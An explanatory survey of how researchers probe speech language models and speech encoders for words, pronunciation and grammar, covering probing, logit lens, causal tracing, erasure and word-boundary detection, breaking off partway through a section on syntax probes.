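# How speech language models represent the meaning of spoken sentences

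## What is a speech language model, and how do researchers look inside one?

A speech language model is a language model that takes spoken audio as input and answers in text or speech. Researchers also call these systems spoken language models, speech LLMs or audio language models. Their core is a neural network that predicts the next token in a sequence (in text, a word or a piece of one), adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

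The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text language model answers it, and a synthesiser speaks the answer. In *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) call the cascade a strong baseline but also give reasons to replace it. A transcript drops the speaker's tone and emotion, a recognition mistake carries into the answer, and running several systems in a row takes time.

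Researchers have measured in some detail how speech models represent sounds, pronunciations and where words begin and end. They know much less about how these models represent a whole sentence, including its grammar, its topic and what it claims. At every layer, a network holds a vector called a hidden state for each position in its input. This vector is a list of numbers, with 768 in small speech models and around 4,000 in larger language models. Here, a network "represents" a property of a sentence if someone can work out that property from these numbers.

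### One sentence, from sound to answer

Suppose a person says "The capital of Italy is" and stops. The recording is a waveform lasting about a second and a half. At the usual rate of 16,000 measurements a second, it contains about 24,000 numbers.

A speech encoder turns those numbers into a much shorter sequence of vectors, one for each frame, or time step. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Its encoder starts from a spectrogram, which gives the energy in each of 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows taken every 10 milliseconds, and then halves the number of time steps. The encoder in *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) works on the raw waveform. Both produce one frame for every 20 milliseconds, so about 75 for this sentence.

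The frames then pass through a stack of transformer layers, 12 or 24 in wav2vec 2.0 and 32 in the largest Whisper. Each layer updates every frame's vector using the vectors of earlier and later frames. This makes the model harder to study, because after a few layers the vector for a moment in the middle of "Italy" may also contain information about "capital", which came before it, or "is", which comes after it.

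What the vectors represent depends on how the encoder learned. A self-supervised speech model learns from audio alone. Baevski and colleagues hide about half of the frames, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds, and for each hidden frame the network has to pick out the true content from among 100 decoys taken from the same recording. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first group frames into clusters of similar sound, then train their network to predict which cluster each hidden frame belongs to. A gap of 300 milliseconds can cover a short word, so the network does well only if it has learned which sounds tend to occur together. Hsu and colleagues argue that HuBERT therefore has to learn an acoustic model and a language model at once.

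Whisper's encoder was trained as part of a speech-recognition system on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and training rewarded whatever helped the system write the right words. Any rule of grammar reflected in its vectors may therefore have come from the transcripts, whereas one reflected in HuBERT's vectors came from the sound.

A text language model cannot use an encoder's vectors directly, so one common solution is an adapter, which converts them into the kind of vectors the model normally gets from text. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, connected an encoder that began as Whisper's to the text model Qwen-7B, with a pooling layer in between that leaves one vector for every 40 milliseconds of audio. *Voxtral* (2025) describes the same arrangement with a fourfold reduction in the number of vectors, to one for every 80 milliseconds.

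Ultravox is a speech language model from the company Fixie.ai. *Sunflower-Speech*, the model page of a system for Ugandan languages that copies Ultravox's design, describes the adapter as two layers that stack eight frames at a time, so each vector covers 160 milliseconds. The prompt to Ultravox is ordinary text with a placeholder, which the software replaces with the audio vectors. According to *Model Card for Ultravox*, Fixie.ai trains the adapter and fine-tunes the encoder to match the outputs of the text model, while keeping the language model frozen. Because this is the same language model that answers written prompts, the audio vectors have to be in a form it could already process.

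The other common design turns speech into something like text. *Spirit LM* (Nguyen, Muller and colleagues, 2024) adds 501 tokens to the text model Llama 2, each standing for a cluster of similar HuBERT vectors. The system produces 25 of these tokens per second of speech, then merges repeats. The training data included speech alone, text alone, and sentences that switch between the two at word boundaries. For example, "The capital" might appear as text and "of Italy" as speech tokens. Nguyen and colleagues expected this interleaved training to teach the model which stretches of sound go with which words. A second version adds tokens for pitch and speaking style.

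Some papers call speech tokens of this kind "semantic tokens", but Arora and colleagues point out that they stand for something close to speech sounds and do not typically carry meaning.

Either route gives the language model a sequence to continue, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Ideally, "Rome" gets the highest probability. SpiRit-LM can also reply in speech tokens, which a separate network turns back into sound.

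The table follows the same second and a half through each design, on the assumption that "Italy" takes 0.4 seconds to say.

| System | Speech covered by one vector or token | Whole sentence | "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Whisper's encoder | 20 ms | about 75 | 20 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 40 ms | about 38 | 10 |
| SpiRit-LM | 40 ms, before merging repeats | at most 38 | at most 10 |
| Voxtral | 80 ms | about 19 | 5 |
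| Ultravox | 160 ms | about 10 | 2 or 3 |
| A text language model | not applicable | about 5 | 1 |

### Why speech is harder to analyse than text

To study what a text model has learned about "Italy", a researcher can look up the token "Italy". Speech has no such token. The boundaries between sound units are unknown, and there is no lexicon of units to begin with. Hsu and colleagues list these as problems for training, but they are equally problems for analysis. To find a word in a recording, the researcher needs a forced aligner, a program that uses the recording and its transcript to estimate when each word starts and stops. Any error in these estimates carries over into the results. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) trace how SpiRit-LM recalls facts. They had to align the recordings before they could run their experiment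 on speech, and then checked the alignments by hand.

After locating a word in the audio, researchers must choose which of its frames to examine. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) note that a spoken word covers a variable number of speech tokens and that no fixed position among them reliably carries the most information. They therefore count a word as recovered if it appears at any position in its span. This is reasonable but generous, since a word with ten positions gets ten chances. Averaging over the span can miss words instead, because it dilutes a signal present in only one or two frames.

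The last difficulty is that a speech vector mixes the words with the voice. The written word "Italy" enters a text model as the same vector every time, but the spoken word produces different frames each time, even when the same person repeats it. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders*, describe encoders as mixing pitch, loudness, syntax and semantics in one distributed code. To separate the text from the acoustics, they first learn a vector that keeps only what a transcript could contain, then a second vector for any other information in the sound that is relevant to the task.

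Without such a separation, researchers can easily misinterpret their results. A classifier that learns to tell questions from statements using an encoder's vectors may be relying on the grammar of questions, or on the rise in pitch that often ends them. Synthetic speech gives researchers tight control over the wording, but a classifier trained on it may pick up quirks of the synthesiser, as Billa (2026) warns in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*.

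### What there is to find in a sentence

Sentence meaning is too broad to test all at once, so experiments on speech models test parts of it separately. One part is grammatical structure, for instance whether the model's states distinguish "The capital of Italy is" from "The capital of Italy are". These two form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in only one word or word ending and only one of them is acceptable.

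Another is similarity of meaning. An encoder should place "Rome is Italy's capital" closer to "The Italian seat of government is Rome", which shares few words with it, than to "Milan is Italy's capital", which shares nearly all of them. An encoder that tracks only sound or vocabulary places it closer to the sentence about Milan.

Meaning also includes the entity a sentence is about and the fact it states, here Italy and the location of its capital. Finally, the voice can change what the words convey. A rising tone turns "The capital of Italy is Rome" into a question, and a sarcastic one can reverse its meaning. A plain transcript leaves out these cues, though it may include a question mark.

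Two research traditions use the word "subject" differently. The grammatical subject is the noun phrase that the verb agrees with. In "The capital of Italy is", the grammatical subject is "the capital of Italy", and the verb is singular because "capital" is. The factual subject is the entity that the statement is about, which in the literature on how models recall facts is "Italy". Replacing "Italy" with "Peru" changes the right answer from Rome to Lima but leaves the grammar unchanged. Replacing "capital" with "capitals" requires a different verb form, though the sentence is still about Italy. The two kinds of subject are easy to confuse because they sometimes coincide, as in "Italy has its capital in". Evidence that a model tracks verb agreement in speech is therefore not evidence that it has identified the country whose capital it needs to recall.

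### The methods

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained on hidden states to test whether they carry some piece of information. Billa, for example, took hidden states from nine layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio on 1,000 utterances and fitted a linear regression to predict the pitch of the voice from them. If the regression predicts well on data held back from training, the states carry information about pitch. A good score can still be misleading if the probe relies on something that is only correlated with the target. Common words are easier to guess than rare ones, so Sternberg and colleagues score each word against 20 others of similar frequency.

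A low probe score shows even less. Billa also trained a probe to spell out the transcript character by character, and it recovered about 3% of the characters at the point where speech enters Ultravox's language model. Yet Ultravox sorts spoken news items into four topics with 83% accuracy, so the words must be present there in some form. The score may be low partly because this kind of probe can produce at most one character per vector. "The capital of Italy is" has 23 characters, counting spaces, but only about ten vectors.

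The logit lens needs no training. The last step of a language model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that step to a state from a middle layer. At some frame of the spoken word "Italy", the highest-scoring token might be the written word "Italy", even if the model wasn't asked to transcribe. The method misses information stored in a format that doesn't line up with the model's output layer. It also can't be applied directly to an encoder such as HuBERT, which has no written vocabulary to score. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer et al., 2025) adapts the logit lens and other tools from text models to speech recognisers.

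Causal tracing intervenes in the computation. The researcher runs the model three times:

- on the intact sentence, saving all the hidden states;
- on a damaged version, with random noise added to the vectors for "Italy", so that "Rome" becomes unlikely;
- on the damaged version again, but with one hidden state put back from the intact run.

The indirect effect of that one state is how much of the right answer it brings back:

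IE = P(Rome | damaged input, one state restored) − P(Rome | damaged input)

With invented numbers, if "Rome" has a probability of 0.05 after the damage and 0.35 after the repair, the state has an indirect effect of 0.30. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which states can restore the answer. A large effect is evidence that the state matters for the answer, but not evidence of what it encodes. A small effect is harder to interpret in speech than in text, since the aligner may have put the damage in the wrong place. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a teaching page on interpretability, adds that such interventions generally require many passes through the network to test every component, and that the researcher needs to know beforehand what to look for.

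Concept erasure tests whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the hidden states. Researchers use labelled examples to compute the directions from which a linear probe could read the property, delete those directions while the model runs, and check whether its answers get worse. Billa did this at nine layers at once, so that the model could not recover the property from an untouched layer, and also deleted random directions as a control. Erasure removes only what a linear probe could read, so the property may remain in a non-linear form. It can also remove other information. When Billa erased pitch and loudness from Qwen2-Audio, the text in the hidden states also became harder to read, so a drop in accuracy there does not prove that the model was using pitch.

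These methods all start from a property that researchers have chosen to look for. A sparse autoencoder works without one. It is a second network trained to re-express each hidden state as a few active features out of a very large number, with the aim that each feature will represent one concept that can be named. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, applied the technique to audio language models because single neurons in these models respond to several unrelated concepts. They collected the clips that most strongly activate each feature, named the features by automatic captioning, and then tested the names with human raters and by steering, which means changing a feature and observing what the model does. Each name still summarizes only a few clips, and a concept may be missing from the list only because the autoencoder did not isolate it.

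### Present and used

A hidden state can carry information that plays no part in the answer, such as the speaker's identity. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) covers a wide range of encoders whose vectors hold traits of the speaker, none of which a model needs to complete "The capital of Italy is". Probes and the logit lens can show that information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes. Causal tracing and erasure do this, as does steering with autoencoders.

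Billa's results on pitch and loudness illustrate why being able to read a property off a model's states doesn't show that the model uses it. At Ultravox's last probed layer, a linear regression still accounts for 31% of the variation in pitch and 83% of the variation in loudness. But erasing the directions that carry them lowered the model's accuracy at recognising emotions in television dialogue only from 40.8% to 37.7%. This doesn't prove that Ultravox ignores the voice, since linear erasure may leave something behind. Being able to read grammar or meaning off a model's states doesn't show that the model uses them either.

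### The gap

Modica and colleagues say that earlier work on speech models looked at features such as word boundaries and pronunciation, which leaves open how the models encode properties of the sentence, such as its factual subject. In *Tutorial on Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models*, Chrupała, Bentum and colleagues say that interpretability research on speech has lagged behind the equivalent work on text and images.

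All the methods above need access to hidden states, so they only work on models whose developers publish the weights. Billa could compare the answers of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with those of other systems, but could not probe it, because Google offers it only as an online service. The evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, mostly small ones, and not from the strongest commercial voice systems. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (August 2026) uses a typical set of models, Audio Flamingo 3, Phi-4-MM, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, which have between 5.6 and 9.8 billion parameters each. Three of the four use the same audio encoder, Whisper-large-v3, so a result that holds for all three may be due to Whisper.

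## What do speech encoders know about word boundaries and pronunciation?

To work out who did what in a spoken sentence, a speech language model needs the words, and it can use only what its encoder passes on. The encoder's vectors must therefore carry some information about which word a stretch of sound belongs to and where that word ends. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?* (Pasad, Chien and colleagues, 2023) compared ten self-supervised speech models on both points. Most later work on words in speech encoders either uses its methods or disputes what its results mean.

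The ten models include wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, a Microsoft model trained much like HuBERT but on audio with added noise and overlapping voices. The rest also learned from video of speakers' lips or from pictures paired with spoken captions.

### Matching a layer against descriptions of words

The score of a trained probe depends partly on how its designer built it. To avoid this, Pasad and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique with an exact solution. It starts from many recorded words and two vectors for each. One vector, x, is the encoder's, usually averaged over the word's frames. The other, y, describes the word. The analysis finds weights v for x and weights w for y such that the two weighted sums rise and fall together across the words as closely as possible:

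ρ₁ = max over v and w of corr(vᵀx, wᵀy)

It then finds another pair of weights with the same aim, but requires the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as the shorter vector has dimensions. The reported score, which runs from 0 to 1, is an average of these correlations that counts a direction more heavily if it accounts for more of the data. Pasad and colleagues computed it on data they had not used to fit the weights.

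The description y is different for each property. For word identity, y is a list of 500 numbers, one per word in the sample, with a 1 for the right word and 0 elsewhere. For pronunciation, y is 128 numbers from a separate network trained to place a written word close to recordings of it. For part of speech, y is 45 proportions calculated from a hand-labelled text collection, so "light" has 0.52 for noun, 0.41 for adjective, 0.05 for proper noun and 0.02 for verb. For word sense, y is 41 proportions, and "family" has 0.96 for group and 0.04 for act.

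The part-of-speech and sense vectors describe a word in general, so "light" gets the same 45 numbers in "turn on the light" and "a light suitcase". A high correlation therefore means that the encoder's vectors correspond to how English speakers typically use a word, but it doesn't show that they reflect its use in a particular sentence.

All ten encoders correlated with all four kinds of description, but at different depths. Pronunciation matched best at lower layers than part of speech and sense did. In the smaller models, the same middle layers matched both part of speech and sense best. An earlier paper from Pasad's group, *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021), found a similar progression in wav2vec 2.0, with acoustic detail first, then speech sounds, word identity and some word meaning. After the middle layers, the vectors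 became more like the input again, as one might expect of a model trained to pick out the original content of a hidden frame.

Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022), in *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, then showed that not all speech encoders return to the input in this way. Across 11 models, those trained to recover their own low-level features, such as wav2vec 2.0, carried most word information in the middle layers, while those trained to predict cluster labels from an inner layer, such as HuBERT and WavLM, carried it nearer the top. The training objective explained this pattern better than the training data did. Probing only the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 would therefore underestimate how much word information the model carries.

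### The middle of a word

"Italy" spreads over about 20 frames, and the 2023 study suggests examining those near the middle. Pasad and colleagues represented each word by a single frame, taken from one of five evenly spaced points, and also by the average of each quarter of the word. In every encoder they tested, the centre frame alone correlated with word identity as strongly as the average of the whole word, and so did the averages of the second and third quarters. Frames near the edges correlated less strongly.

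They also tested the encoders on the practical task of deciding whether two recordings contain the same word. The simplest method averages each recording's frames and compares the averages by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. On this test wav2vec 2.0 did much worse than the best models, although its correlation with word identity was about as high as theirs. A small recurrent network trained on roughly 10,000 labelled word recordings nearly closed the gap. It reached an average precision (1 is perfect) of 0.93 with wav2vec 2.0 features, 0.94 with HuBERT and 0.95 with the smaller WavLM, against 0.84 for an earlier system that used ordinary spectrogram features. The wav2vec 2.0 features therefore contained the information, but the distances between their averages did not reveal it. The later dispute about whether encoders learn words at all comes from the same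 difference between what a fitted method can extract and what plain distances show.

### Finding where words begin and end

To look for word boundaries, Pasad and colleagues relied on distances alone. Their detector has no trained parts:

1. Run the sentence through the encoder, take the frames from one layer, and rescale each dimension to have mean zero and equal variance across the sentence.
2. Measure how much each frame differs from the next, by cosine or Euclidean distance.
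3. Smooth the resulting curve with a moving average.
4. Mark a boundary at each peak that stands out from its surroundings by more than a set threshold.
5. Count a boundary as correct if it lies within 20 milliseconds, or one frame, of a real one.

Suppose the differences between successive frames where "capital" meets "of" are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging each of the middle five values with its two neighbors gives 0.23, 0.43, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.27. The peak of 0.50 is 0.23 above the higher of the two valleys beside it, so the detector marks a boundary there if its threshold is below 0.23.

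The method needs no training but uses labels. Pasad and colleagues chose the distance measure, smoothing window and threshold by trying combinations on about 2,000 sentences with known boundaries, from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. They then tested the best layer of each model on Buckeye, a corpus of conversational English. The scores below are percentages. Precision is the share of proposed boundaries that are real, recall is the share of real boundaries found, and F1 combines the two. The R-value also penalises proposing too many boundaries.

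| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier: dynamic programming over phoneme-like units | 35.3 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 44.3 |
| Earlier: attention patterns in VG-HuBERT | 36.2 | 32.2 | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Detector on wav2vec 2.0, layer 7 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 34.3 | 8.9 |
| Detector on WavLM, layer 8 | 31.9 | 45.7 | 37.6 | 30.7 |
| Detector on HuBERT, layer 9 | 33.8 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 34.9 |
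| Detector on VG-HuBERT, layer 10 | 36.0 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 39.5 |

VG-HuBERT is a version of HuBERT trained further on pictures with spoken captions. The simple detector had a higher F1 than both earlier methods with three of the four encoders, but its R-values are lower because it proposes too many boundaries. It proposed about 1.4 boundaries for each real one with HuBERT and 1.7 with wav2vec 2.0 (recall divided by precision). With HuBERT, roughly two of every three proposed boundaries were wrong, and the detector missed more than half of the real ones.

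Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper (2024), in *Unsupervised Word Discovery*, added a second stage that groups the detected segments into a vocabulary, and tested the system on five languages. They used a stricter measure that counts a word as found only if both its boundaries are correct. With an encoder trained only on English speech, the combined precision and recall was 24.0% for English, 22.7% for Mandarin and 10.9% for German.

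Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper (2025), in *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?*, found "greatest" cut down to "great", and the detector splitting "them before" into "them-be" and "fore". It is not simply a syllable detector, since on LibriSpeech it found 42.5% of word boundaries but only 32.0% of syllable boundaries. It seems to mark places where the vectors change sharply, which coincide with the ends of words more often than with the ends of syllables.

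Some cuts also match word boundaries by chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Interpreting and Evaluating Dynamic-Rate Speech Codec Boundaries*, while studying how to compress speech into tokens of varying length. Evenly spaced cuts, at about six a second, scored an F1 of 0.29 against real word boundaries with a tolerance of 40 milliseconds. Cuts placed where neighbouring frames differ in a late layer of the speech recogniser SenseVoice scored 0.45. For individual speech sounds, the same comparison gave almost equal scores of 0.50 and 0.52.

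Wang and colleagues then repeated the analysis at every layer of four encoders. In SenseVoice and Whisper, the boundaries agreed better with words and syllables in deeper layers, and Whisper's agreement was highest in its last layer. In HuBERT and WavLM, agreement with words fluctuated without rising. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training on transcripts, which rewards a recogniser for organising sound into written units. The cause remains uncertain because the four encoders also differ in size and training data. The finding still matters for speech language models, because many of them use Whisper's encoder, while most of the research on words concerns HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0.

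### Words, or only strings of sounds?

Researchers agree that speech encoders represent pronunciation well. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, examined 96 languages and found directions in the encoders' vectors that correspond to features of speech sounds, such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that separates d from t. Subtracting the vector for t from the vector for d and adding the difference to the vector for p gives a vector close to the one for b.

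In a follow-up, *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) showed that one frame carries features of the previous and next sounds as well as its own. The directions for the three positions are roughly at right angles, so "this sound is voiced" does not get mixed up with "the last sound was voiced". In WavLM the signal weakens for adjacent sounds and almost disappears two sounds away. HuBERT behaves similarly on English and less clearly on other languages, and wav2vec 2.0 shows the pattern only weakly. This encoding of neighbouring sounds may partly explain why the middle of a word identifies it best, since near an edge one of the three sounds belongs to a different word.

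The evidence about words is hard to interpret because speech encoders also represent pronunciation in detail. Apart from homophones, a word's sounds determine which word it is, and a dictionary then gives its usual part of speech and senses. If an encoder represented only accurate sequences of sounds, its representations would still correlate with all four of Pasad's descriptions.

Choi, Pasad and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Speech Representations are More Phonetic than Semantic*, tried to separate sound from meaning using pairs of words that sound alike, such as "dog" and "dig", and pairs that mean nearly the same, such as "dog" and "puppy". They took synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. To find near-homophones, they counted how many phonemes (the speech sounds that distinguish words) one must change, add or drop to turn one word into the other, and divided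 by the length of the longer word. Pairs that scored 0.4 or below qualified, such as "mind" and "mound" at 0.25. Only about one random pair in a thousand meets this threshold.

Choi and colleagues cut each word out of its sentence, fed it to the encoder, averaged its frames and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of words. Random pairs served as a baseline, which is needed because the raw similarities are all close to 1. Near-homophones were closer together than synonyms at every layer of all six models, which included wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Synonyms were only slightly closer than random pairs. The researchers concluded that sound dominates meaning throughout these encoders. The test can't measure meaning that depends on context, because the encoder received each word without the rest of its sentence.

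Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, object to measuring this with cosine similarity because it uses all of a vector's dimensions at once. If 20 of 768 dimensions identified the word perfectly while the others tracked its sound, "dog" and "dig" would still be close neighbours. Choi and colleagues had themselves warned that whether vectors contain information is a separate question from how far apart they are.

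Sauter, Zuidema and de Heer Kloots (2025), in *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding*, give an example of information that plain distances do not reveal. They repeated the word-pair test with similar results, then took one speaker's recordings of 117 words in nine groups by meaning, such as vegetables, emotions and musical instruments. They chose words within each group that sounded unlike one another. They then computed the eight directions that best separate the labelled groups. Along these directions, the groups were fairly distinct in layer 7 of wav2vec 2.0, which scored 0.50 for concrete words and 0.54 for abstract words on a scale from 0 (overlapping groups) to 1 (tight, well-separated groups).

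That result needs some caution because, with 768 dimensions and only 117 words, a projection fitted to the labels can find separations that would not hold for new words. The study's check, which drops one whole group at a time, does not test for this. The text model BERT scored only 0.34 on the abstract groups, and it would be surprising if wav2vec 2.0 really organised abstract meaning better than BERT. Fitting does not guarantee a high score, however, since a version of wav2vec 2.0 trained further on pictures and captions scored 0.14 and 0.21 under the same procedure.

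### Subtracting the sounds

Huo and Dunbar removed the pronunciation from encoder vectors and tested whether the word could still be identified. They used the smaller versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on a LibriSpeech subset in which a forced aligner had labelled every frame with its phoneme and one of 8,217 words. After rescaling the vectors, they fitted a regression that predicts a frame's vector from its phoneme label alone. The prediction is close to the average vector of all frames with that label. They subtracted this prediction from each frame's vector and trained a linear probe to identify the word from what remained of a single frame.

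In a simplified example with three-number vectors, a frame on the weak vowel between t and l in "Italy" has the vector (2.0, 1.0, 0.6), and the average over all frames of that vowel, in any word, is (1.5, 0.2, 0.6). Subtracting the average leaves (0.5, 0.8, 0.0). If the probe can still identify "Italy" from this remainder, it is using something other than the vowel's typical sound.

The probe could be using the neighbouring sounds, since a single frame carries information about those too. Huo and Dunbar therefore also subtracted averages for each phoneme paired with the sound before or after it, and for triples. The triple here is t, weak vowel, l, which also occurs in "capital". Suppose the average for that triple is (1.8, 0.6, 0.6). The remainder is then (0.2, 0.4, 0.0), which on average contains nothing that "Italy" and "capital" share at this point. A probe that can still tell the two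 words apart has to rely on information from further away.

When computing the averages, Huo and Dunbar left out triples of sounds that contain an entire word. In "is", for example, the vowel and the sounds on either side of it contain the whole word, so subtracting that triple's average might remove information about the word as well as its sounds.

Subtracting single phonemes barely affected the probe. Its accuracy still peaked at somewhat more than 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting pairs lowered accuracy a little more, mainly in earlier layers. Subtracting triples lowered it substantially almost everywhere, but the effect was mixed in the best layers, with a clear drop for words of three to six phonemes.

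The probe still identified those words much more often than guessing would. Always choosing the most common word of the right length is correct for 14.9% of frames in three-phoneme words, 0.4% in four-phoneme words and 0.1% in five-phoneme words such as "Italy". Choosing the most common word that contains the triple would be right 50.3% of the time, and the probe did better than that even with the triple's average removed.

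The subtraction left behind some phoneme information that it should have removed. Huo and Dunbar trained a probe to identify the phoneme, and its accuracy in HuBERT's layer 9 fell from 86% to 28% after the subtraction, still above the 11.6% from always guessing the most common phoneme. They traced much of the remainder to their exception for short words. Without the exception, accuracy fell below 16% in layers 1 to 10 of both models. They also note that the leftover phoneme information is about the same across the middle layers while word accuracy varies, which suggests that the two probes rely on different information.

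In HuBERT's convolutional layer, which comes before its transformer layers, the subtraction raised the probe's accuracy on phonemes from 46% to 78%. The procedure uses the correct label to decide what to subtract, so subtracting an inaccurate average can add information about the label to the vector. The phoneme test shows no sign of this in the best word layers. The description of the five-fold cross-validation also does not specify whether all the frames from one spoken word stay in the same fold. If they do not, the probe could do well partly by recognising recordings from its training data.

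Huo and Dunbar next applied the subtraction to word discovery, using layer 9 of HuBERT with Malan and colleagues' boundary detector and clustering. Edit distance in the table is the average difference in pronunciation between segments that the system put in the same cluster, so lower is better. The word score is an F1 that counts a word as correct only if both its edges are right. For all three measures, 1 means 100%.

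| Information subtracted | Edit distance | Word score | R-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.162 | 0.513 |
| Phoneme | 0.463 | 0.169 | 0.513 |
| Phoneme and the one before | 0.490 | 0.162 | 0.506 |
| Phoneme and the one after | 0.474 | 0.160 | 0.502 |
| Three phonemes | 0.556 | 0.136 | 0.474 |

Subtracting single phonemes made the clusters purer and hardly changed the boundaries. Edit distance also improved with two other detector settings, though with one of them only from 0.443 to 0.439. Subtracting triples made everything worse, perhaps because some sound sequences are rare inside words and so help mark where a word ends. Huo and Dunbar present the improvement as support for the idea that sound can mask other information. Subtraction is not a practical method, since it needs the phoneme labels that word discovery is meant to do without.

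Even when the word boundaries are known, a speech encoder's vectors for different recordings of the same word do not form one tight cluster. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025), in *Unsupervised lexicon learning from speech is limited by representations rather than clustering*, gave their system the true boundaries, and its best English clusters were only 89.6% pure, meaning that about one segment in ten was in a cluster dominated by another word. When they replaced every recording of a word with nearly the same vector, purity rose to 100%. When they instead kept the real vectors and started the clustering from the correct grouping, the algorithm moved away from it and purity fell to 81.5%. A linear probe trained on labels can find directions along which the recordings of "Italy" are close together, but the encoder itself does not give them nearly the same vector, whereas a text model has a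 single vector for the word.

### What identifying a word leaves open

Huo and Dunbar cautiously conclude that HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 treat words as units to some extent. Their subtraction stops at three phonemes because longer sequences are too rare to give reliable averages, so an encoder that gathered all five sounds of "Italy" into each frame would pass the test without representing the word separately from its sounds. They argue that training did not force the models to do this. HuBERT's shortest hidden stretch lasts 200 milliseconds, or about three phonemes, and the clusters it has to predict come from individual frames. They tested only English audiobooks.

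Recognizing a word is also different from knowing what it means in a sentence. Choi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a test can easily fail to distinguish the two. Speech encoders had scored above 99% on Fluent Speech Commands, a dataset of spoken commands classified by what the speaker wants, and researchers had taken such scores as evidence of understanding. Choi and colleagues replaced each recording with counts of each word in it, which carry no information about meaning or order. A simple decision tree trained on these counts scored 100% on the original test.

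The same caution applies to a word's role in a sentence. Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, trained a projection of wav2vec 2.0's vectors to bring frames of the same word together and push different words apart. They then added and subtracted the projected vectors to compare word endings. The change from "daughter" to "daughters", added to "own", should lead to "owns" if the encoder treats the two endings as the same sound, and elsewhere if it separates plural nouns from verbs.

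In the projection, a noun's plural ending led to "owns" nearly as well as a verb's own ending did. When all 334,008 recorded words were ranked by closeness to the predicted point, crossing from nouns to verbs or back moved the target only 7.1 places on average, compared with 34.7 in wav2vec 2.0's original vectors. The encoder carries some information about whether an ending belongs to a noun or a verb, but the directions that best tell words apart largely leave it out. Even the change from "beside" to "besides", which is not an inflection, worked like a plural.

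Homophones are a harder test because they can't be told apart by sound. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound identical, and a listener relies on cues such as the preceding article. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) found that encoder-only models use these cues to reach the right transcription. In encoder-decoder models such as Whisper, it is mostly the decoder that resolves homophones. Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder without the decoder, so if the finding carries over, Qwen2-Audio's language model has to make these distinctions itself.

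## Do speech encoders represent the grammar of a sentence, including its subject?

To understand "The authors of the book are French", a listener has to recognise the words and also work out that the authors, not the book, are French. *Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) uses this sentence to explain why a speech encoder might learn grammar from audio alone. If self-supervised training hides the word "are", a network that keeps track of the plural subject "authors" can rule out "is".

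### Early tests on whole sentences

Shen and colleagues tested wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and two models trained on pictures with spoken captions. They used about 24,600 audiobook recordings and 27,500 spoken captions, and averaged the frames of each one into a single vector per layer. An automatic parser built a tree from each transcript, showing how its phrases nest. For example, in "The capital of Italy attracts tourists", the phrase "of Italy" is part of "the capital of Italy", which is part of the whole sentence.

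Shen and colleagues then applied two probes. One, TreeDepth, is a regression that predicts how many levels the tree has. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so a probe could do well from sentence length alone. To measure this, they also ran the regression on the word count alone and on a bag of words, which records the words in a sentence but not their order.

TreeKernel tests whether sentences with similar structures have similar vectors:

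1. Set aside 200 anchor sentences.
2. Compare each remaining sentence's vector with the vector of every anchor, which gives 200 similarity scores.
3. Strip the words from the trees and compare the sentence's tree with every anchor's tree, scoring each pair by the proportion of tree fragments they share.
4. Fit a regression that predicts the tree similarities from the vector similarities, and test it on held-out sentences.

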